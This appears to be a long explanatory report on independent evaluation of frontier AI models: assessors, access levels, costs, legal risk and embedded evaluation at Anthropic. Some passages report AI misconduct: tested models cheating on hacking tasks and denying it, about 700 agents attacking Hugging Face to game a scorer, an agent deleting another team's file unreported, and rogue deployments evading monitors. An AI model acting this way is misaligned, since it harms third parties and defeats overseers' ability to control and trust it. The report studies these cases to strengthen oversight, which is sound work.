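# Third-party evaluation of AI models: how an industry of independent assessors could grow

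## What outside evaluation of AI models is and who does it

Third-party evaluation of AI models is the assessment of AI systems by people who do not work for the company that built them. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and run most of the safety tests on them. When they release a model, they usually publish the results in a long document called a system card. An outside assessor may repeat some of those tests, run different ones, or examine how the company decided that the model was ready for release.

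### Five terms and one claim

People in the field use several terms for outside evaluation, often loosely. Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

An *evaluation* is a test or study of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, an assessor might give the model a few hundred hard virology questions and compare its score with that of trained virologists. A working group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, distinguishes four things such a test may examine: the bare model, the model as configured for users, the safeguards around it, or the difference the model makes to what people can do. NTI (2026) adds that none of these measures biological risk directly. A model that outscores virologists knows a lot of virology, but how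 much that would help someone make a weapon is a matter of judgement.

*Verification* is narrower, because the assessor checks only whether a specific claim by the developer is true, such as that the model scored below the company's own danger threshold. An assessor who confirms this claim may still think the threshold is poorly chosen.

An *audit* is a structured examination of a company's systems and practices against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. An auditor checking the bioweapon claim would want to know who approved the release, whether the safeguards also cover the copies that employees use, and how easily someone could steal the model and remove its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for this wider view in *Frontier AI Auditing* because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

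*Certification* is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A certifier of our model would need a standard for biological safety. In its August 2025 report *Third-Party Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, noted a lack of technical standards even for testing dangerous capabilities. *Accreditation* is a finding by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do its work, which for our model means judging biological claims. Brundage and colleagues recommended in January 2026 that the field set up an accreditation programme.

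### Three jobs for an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work on a developer's safety claims into three functions, some of which should reassure people much more than others.

The first is confirmation, in which the assessor examines work the developer has already done. That can mean rerunning the developer's tests, or reviewing whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. It can also mean following the developer's reasoning from test scores to the decision to release. OpenAI used outsiders this way for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside groups had the resources to repeat that, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and the results. According to OpenAI's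 *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their comments changed the final procedure, and the company published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

The forum calls the second function robustness. Here the assessor tests the claim with its own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. This can catch a mistake that an exact rerun would repeat.

Supplementation, the third, means lending the developer expertise or extra staff. OpenAI has had biologists try out their own scenarios on a model and score how much it would help a novice. The system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's November 2026 model, includes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The forum says supplementation is more about designing specialised tests or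 adding capacity than judging safety claims. Readers can therefore learn little from an outsider's name in a system card unless they know which job the outsider did. The forum's report leaves out audits of whole companies, which its own members would be subject to.

### One evaluation from start to finish

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates to trace the testing from start to finish.

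Such work begins with an agreement on scope and terms. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, an unreleased model's outputs are the company's confidential information, and the assessor must get written approval before publishing anything. Assessors also sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay them, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. SecureBio has its own rules, which build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors. SecureBio chooses its own methods, asks for copies of the model without safety filters or safety training, and states in its report if it had too little access to judge something.

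On October 26, 2026, SecureBio received access to several variants of the same underlying model. One had its biological classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get. The team ran question-and-answer tests, had the model work through long computer tasks as an agent, measured how often it refused hazardous requests, and had its own virologists question it by hand. The model got about 61% right on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

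The finding that mattered came from a test in which an agent tries to get around the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test, but the new one refused only 2.1%. The versions meant for customers still blocked everything. However, attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and a company may switch them off for trusted users, so a model that also refuses by itself provides a second safeguard. After SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

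New release candidates arrived on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The public summary followed on December 2, about two weeks after the release.

SecureBio had 15 working days from first access to final report, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. The company's review of the draft is another weakness. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for it to redact, but does not let them hide unfavourable results. OpenAI's published excerpts describe a broader right to approve the text. If the two disagreed, their contract would determine which rule applied, but Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see such contracts.

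### How much the assessor gets to see

The conclusions an assessor can draw depend heavily on access. The table lists the main levels of access, again using the claim that a model cannot seriously help with a biological weapon.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What that supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as a customer does, after release | Whether an ordinary user can get help today |
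| Programming interface before release | Send large numbers of prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | A dangerous answer refutes the claim; finding none shows only that these prompts failed |
| Model with safeguards removed | Run the same tests without refusals or filters | An estimate of what an attacker who beat the safeguards would gain |
| Model internals | Retrain the model, read its internal states | A firmer upper limit, and a chance of finding abilities that prompting misses |
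| Internal documents and staff | Read test records and training details, interview employees | Whether the company's account of its own tests and safeguards is true |

The upper rows are weak because the claim is a negative one. No assessor can try every prompt, so a clean result partly reflects the assessor's skill at getting answers out of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the common terms black-box for access to prompts and answers, grey-box for a limited view of the internals, and white-box for a full view. It counts access to a model without safeguards as black-box, since the assessor still sees only the model's answers. With grey-box access, an assessor can retrain the model on new data, which may bring out behaviour that safety training had suppressed. The assessor can also read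 the probability the model gave each possible next word, and so estimate its ability more precisely than by counting right answers.

Companies have reasons to hesitate. A rival can use those same probabilities to help work out the model's size and design, and a copy without safeguards is dangerous if someone malicious gets it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or having assessors work on site.

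Developers also share different amounts of documentation with assessors. Some give just a yes-or-no answer, as when OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit assessor, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Others share full internal reports and transcripts, which let an assessor tell whether a model did badly on a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the testers didn't try very hard to draw it out.

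Evaluators can also be short of time. The assessors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones. The European code calls for "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means in practice.

### Who the assessors are

The best-known assessors are nonprofits. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SecureBio focuses on biology. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. AEF-1 lists Transluce's Conrad Stosz as its first author.

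Specialist companies do similar work. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge, and has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan concentrates on breaking safeguards. Other firms run standard tests on released models and publish rankings, mostly of ability. Artificial Analysis compares models on intelligence, speed and price, and Vals AI compares them on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance.

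Large consultancies are newer to testing frontier models, but they bring staff and long experience of handling clients' secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, alongside METR and SecureBio. Booz Allen, better known as a US government contractor, also sells AI testing.

Some governments have their own institutes for evaluating AI models. In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models a set of hacking tasks and checked for cheating, defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules forbade. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. The monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures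 as lower bounds. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which works on shared methods of measurement and has ten members, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

### What anyone can test without permission

Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments use only public information and public products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, shows how extensive testing of this general kind can be, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. To run tests like these, an assessor needs to prompt a model and run it as an agent, which any paying customer can do.

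In one benchmark, Gray Swan tested how often models could be tricked into helping with biological weapons. The attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. SecureBio had found in its DNA-screening test that the customer versions of GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. The results are compatible because Gray Swan used attacks designed to get past the safeguards, but someone who read only one would get the wrong idea of how safe the model is.

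Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent uses a shortcut to satisfy a task's scoring instead of doing the job properly. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

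A spread that wide is useful to anyone choosing a model, and no single company's system card would show it. Assessors can also run the same tests on models from developers that never invite them in. But these tests happen after release, too late for a finding to delay it, and they don't show what a model could do without its safeguards or how its developer uses it internally.

### From invited tests to public pledges

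Outside testing of frontier models began by invitation. In 2022 OpenAI asked outside experts to try GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could act and copy itself without human help. That team later became METR. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and in 2024 leading developers signed voluntary commitments that included external evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that at an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Other speakers wanted outside researchers to have the legal protection that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already had.

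The work became more regular over the next two years. The European code of 2025 set expectations for access and time, and assessors wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for their own work. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. By September 24, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) described key AI companies as having committed to open their operations to outside evaluators. METR began to receive employee-like access at Anthropic in October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the pilot programme the company announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

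## Why so few organisations evaluate frontier models

An assessor needs a developer's invitation to test an unreleased model or learn how the developer uses its models internally, and the same few groups keep getting invited. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for developers, has worked with the same four. This came to light when Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test Irregular was running, and Willison (2026) noted that Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

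Other obstacles also keep the field small, including computing bills, a shortage of staff and the burden of guarding secrets. But a group that already has access to the models can deal with most of these more easily.

### What an invitation involves

METR's best-known investigation began with an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a hacking test in which they were meant to work in isolation. Some, whose tasks turned out to be impossible, looked for ways to cheat and found one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently to find out how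 the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI invited the investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, to its offices for two days. After they raised questions about the data, the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

The investigators say OpenAI was very forthcoming, but it chose the dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from their review. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report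 notes otherwise.

The investigators also worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write in a footnote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The risk of losing access affected how METR wrote the report even though it takes no money from OpenAI and has plenty from elsewhere, and a new firm with one or two clients would have more to lose.

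Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, complained in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that companies' voluntary disclosures are "only based on their goodwill". Relying on goodwill also tends to favour established evaluators, because a developer with a release date three weeks away will probably call a group whose contract, security and methods it has already checked.

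### The legal risk of testing uninvited

An assessor without an invitation can still test public products, but doing so may break the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and the company's filters receive the same question a criminal would type. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts "without warning, justification, or an opportunity to appeal", and researchers also feared lawsuits.

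An account suspension can end more than one project, since the researcher may need the account for other work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder problems to study or shared their findings only with close contacts. They also report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common such experiences were.

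The paper proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify. Companies that don't do this could at least offer a transparent appeals process to anyone they suspend.

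Progress on protecting outside researchers has been slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that helps firms receive reports of security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy may not cover all AI research. For instance, tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice may not count as looking for a security flaw.

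Legal risk explains less of the concentration than the other causes do. Gray Swan's tracker shows that uninvited testing is possible on a large scale. Even a perfect safe harbour would only protect people testing what they can already access, and would not get them into a developer's offices or give them a model before release.

### Computing bills and who pays them

Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of AI model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI also let them send requests much faster than customers normally can. An outsider analysing the same transcripts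 without OpenAI's help would have had to spend a lot of money and wait a long time for results.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of the organisation's three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. One investigation, which included six days on site, used about $400,000 in credits, or 8% of that amount.

Lack of money does not limit METR, the best-known assessor. By mid-August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times what it had said those three lines of work could use in a year. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A newcomer without METR's record could hardly count on similar support.

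METR's success also makes it harder to start an evaluation business, because a commercial firm has to persuade the same handful of developers to pay for something that looks much like what METR does for free. Whether more customers appear may depend on law and insurance as much as on price.

At a December 2025 briefing for congressional staff, Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the assurance group AVERI, compared AI assurance with financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator that oversees audit firms but does not carry out audits itself, employs about 800 people. Brundage said this is probably more than the whole AI assurance field employs, according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*.

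### Where the people come from

A good evaluator needs to know how to get the best performance from a model, how to run thousands of agents without the software crashing, and enough biology or security to recognise a dangerous answer. Few people can do all of this. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

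Evaluators recruit some of their staff from AI developers. METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI in 2025, and an Anthropic employee joined METR in 2026. Such moves have attracted criticism because of the personal ties they create. In the spring of 2026, METR also recruited from top PhD programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. But developers' former staff know things that new graduates don't about how these companies train, monitor and use their models internally. An outsider can learn some of this on the job, but only with access to a developer.

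The shortage of skilled people extends beyond frontier models. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that assurance firms struggle to find people who know machine learning as well as law and governance, and that nobody has yet settled which combination of skills the work requires.

### Guarding other companies' secrets

An assessor may hold an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or details of how a company trains its systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the precautions one assessor takes. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its output. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them about meeting names that appear on displays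 outside rooms, and about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR does not have a certain model can reveal information.

METR staff can reach most services only from approved devices, which run only approved software. Outside experts test METR's defences at least once a year.

METR had two security incidents in 2026 that it treated as near-misses (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a bug in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the app's page, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which a developer had given METR for free.

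METR did not notice sooner because its normal usage is heavy and error messages are routine in its work with unreleased models. It also received no bill that might have alerted anyone, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. During the same period, a bug in its public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug for a reward. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen any private data.

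Neither incident seems to have exposed a developer's secrets. METR still hired a head of security, planned to add a full-time security engineer, bought more help from its outside consultants, and separated its public services from its internal systems. These are sensible precautions for an organisation with $71 million in commitments. A new firm would need many of them before its first client handed over a model, and would pay for them whether or not it had any clients.

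### Nothing for a newcomer to qualify in

A new evaluator of frontier models has no equivalent of the professional qualifications that a new accountancy practice can point to. AEF-1, the assessors' own standard, to which METR staff contributed, covers independence, access and transparency, but a firm could meet all its conditions and still be bad at finding dangerous abilities.

The UK government considered accrediting assurance firms but concluded that the market was too immature. It also found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UK-accredited body, and that their quality was hard to judge. Developers therefore rely on reputation, which an assessor earns largely by working for developers. New businesses often face this problem, but it is worse here because there are only about half a dozen possible clients and much of the work is confidential.

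### Hundreds of firms that do something else

Official figures for the British AI assurance market look surprisingly large by comparison. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 524 firms employing an estimated 12,572 people. The government repeated the count in September 2025, and the trade body techUK relies on the same 2024 estimates in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*.

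The £1.01 billion reported with these figures is gross value added, roughly what firms produce minus what they buy from other businesses. DSIT published no total for revenue.

Brundage's comparison cannot be right if his field includes everyone in DSIT's count, since Britain alone would then have more than fifteen times as many people as the US audit regulator. It is much more plausible if he means only the people who test frontier models. DSIT's count is broad. Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified businesses that sell assurance among other things, and 33 are companies that use AI and do the assurance work in-house. The remaining 84 are specialists, most of them small. DSIT left out nonprofits, so its count would not include a British equivalent of METR.

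These firms mostly sell advice, training, procedures and software tools. Specialists sell mainly to companies in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. A bank might hire one to check whether its lending software treats some groups of applicants unfairly. The bank controls the software, has the records of past decisions, and wants the check because it worries about regulators or its reputation. Privacy reviews are similar. A management system audit, for example against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, checks whether a company has sound procedures for handling AI and follows them.

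None of this requires the assessor to draw out abilities that the model's developer might have missed. A bias auditor who wanted to test a frontier model for biological risk would need virologists, a version of the model without safeguards, and secure storage for the results. DSIT found that lack of access to models hampers even ordinary third-party assurance, and gave this as a possible reason that developers are the largest group of suppliers.

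Buyers also cannot assume that these firms' tools work. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for instance, how often a model introduces weaknesses into software.

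Some of the 84 specialists could move into frontier work, particularly into reviewing a developer's procedures. Whether it would pay is another matter.

### Illustration: a new firm with twelve specialists

Suppose twelve specialists set up a firm to test frontier models. All the figures here are invented. Each specialist earns $300,000, and benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter, for a total of $4.5 million a year. Security staff, outside testers and protected equipment cost $1 million, and managers, lawyers, insurance and an office cost another $1 million. The firm's fixed costs are therefore $6.5 million a year.

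The firm charges $700,000 per engagement and spends $200,000 of that on computing, half of what the Hugging Face investigation used. The remaining $500,000 goes towards fixed costs, so the firm needs 13 engagements a year to break even. It has six possible frontier clients, and if each hired it twice a year, it would still lose $500,000.

An evaluator with three teams of four people can complete at most 18 engagements a year, if each engagement occupies one team for eight weeks and the teams work 48 weeks a year.

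Suppose businesses that use AI also buy evaluations. A hospital or insurer pays $150,000 for a two-week check of a system it has built on a frontier model. After $30,000 in computing costs, each of these smaller jobs leaves the assessor $120,000.

| Situation | Frontier engagements needed to break even | Average per client if all six buy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays $200,000 for computing | 13 | 2.2 |
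| Developer supplies the computing free, at the same fee | 10 | 1.7 |
| Computing costs $400,000 | 22, more than the staff can do | 3.7 |
| $200,000 computing, plus 20 smaller jobs | 9 | 1.5 |
| $200,000 computing, plus 40 smaller jobs | 4 | 0.7 |

Free computing helps, but the firm still relies on six companies for both its income and its computing. The smaller jobs would strengthen its position more, because with forty of them it could lose two or three frontier clients and survive, so it could more easily refuse a developer's bad terms.

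The firm also has a financial reason to leave the frontier market. With 55 smaller jobs, it would break even without any frontier clients, and it could then cut much of its security spending. This may partly explain why many assurance firms work for banks but few test frontier models.

### Is a small field a good thing?

Some people would conclude from these obstacles that the field is about as large as it should be. If few people can do the work well, more firms may simply mean more bad evaluations, and a bad evaluation of a dangerous model is worse than none if it reassures people. Adding assessors would also spread sensitive material, including models without safeguards, and give attackers more targets. METR takes security seriously and still had two near-misses within a few months.

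The argument about skill is weaker than it looks, because the shortage of skilled people is partly a result of developers restricting access. People learn to investigate a developer's internal systems by doing it, and only invited groups get to practise. METR's hiring suggests that able newcomers can learn, but not that they can learn quickly, so a rapid expansion would probably produce a lot of poor work at first.

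Security is a better reason to use only a few assessors, although relying on so few also creates security risks. An assessor that works with four developers holds secrets from all of them, so one break-in could harm the whole industry. Mistakes in its methods can also affect every client.

The strength of the security argument depends on what the assessor needs to see. It makes sense to let very few organisations hold instructions for making a pathogen, or a model that will supply them, because either could help someone kill people. A leak of test records, release decisions or internal incident reports would mostly hurt the company, and auditors and consultants handle similar commercially sensitive information for thousands of clients. The risk of a leak is therefore a poor reason to have so few assessors reviewing this kind of material.

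## The case for a few expert groups working inside the companies

Some people favour embedded evaluation, with a small number of outside assessors working inside a developer and having almost as much access as an employee. They argue that the most important evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it, that the company cannot publish much of this evidence, and that few outsiders could interpret it anyway. On this view, two or three groups that know a company well will find out more than dozens that test its products from outside.

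### Evidence that stays inside the company

Anthropic says it withholds some safety information from the public because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its answer is to show the information to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and question employees directly.

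Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can miss. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more confident than the company was, and nobody outside could have known that without seeing the private version.

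The evidence can also be hard to interpret. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The company had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size, as any statistician might have, but it also drew on its own earlier research into how badly people answer such questions.

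### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the most ambitious test of this approach so far, a pilot assessment that ran from February 16 to March 16 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

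The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents, and told it privately about incidents. One METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the company's monitoring by acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that this would be very hard for the models of the time.

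METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to a repost of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep such evidence out of the public report but could not rewrite METR's conclusions. The public version still ran to over 300 pages, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

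METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The finding that agents could not have hidden a large deployment is the best argument for embedding evaluators, because they can rarely reach such a reassuring conclusion by prompting alone. METR told its supporters that its broad analysis and deep access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. The pilot also examined each company over a period rather than one model at its release, which makes sense when the models are already in use inside the company.

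METR still had to take some things on trust. It relied in part on reading the models' reasoning, which is less useful if a company has trained a model to make that reasoning look good. The companies assured METR that they had not done this intentionally, and METR lists those assurances as evidence alongside its own experiments.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

The pilot lasted a month. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's in-house risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that the two sides defined in advance, but it decides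 whether a particular fact belongs in one.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. It has also promised that by December 15 it will propose ways governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. It admitted in September that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

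### The November redactions

METR published its first big assessment after the announcement on November 5. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test results, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

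METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

On a published index that combines scores from many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

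METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

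This was not quite a test of the October terms, because METR describes Anthropic's redaction right in this assessment as covering "any non-public information", which is broader than a list of agreed categories. But the reason Anthropic gave, commercial secrecy, would fit into almost any such list.

### How much a redacted report can tell a reader

In the November report, a capable outside team that had seen a lot of internal evidence thought that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic also let unwelcome findings through, and a company's good news is more credible if it can't veto bad news. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

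But the reader can't check METR's reasoning. The index scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, so METR's judgement must depend a good deal on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert who saw the same evidence might reach a different figure.

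Anthropic's agreement doesn't settle the matter either, because the company has seen everything but has its own interests. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that it planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before, even if the finding worries other people.

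Parliament, like the public, has been unable to see the redacted parts of the report. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

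Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, had explained in September why such a trade-off is harmful. The personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions, because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young. Companies make few claims precise enough for anyone to verify, so Cotra wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, and independent scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell a good evaluator from one that is friendly to the companies. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this ideal, and tells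 careful readers that their interpretation of it is about as good as Cotra's own, which could not be said of the November report.

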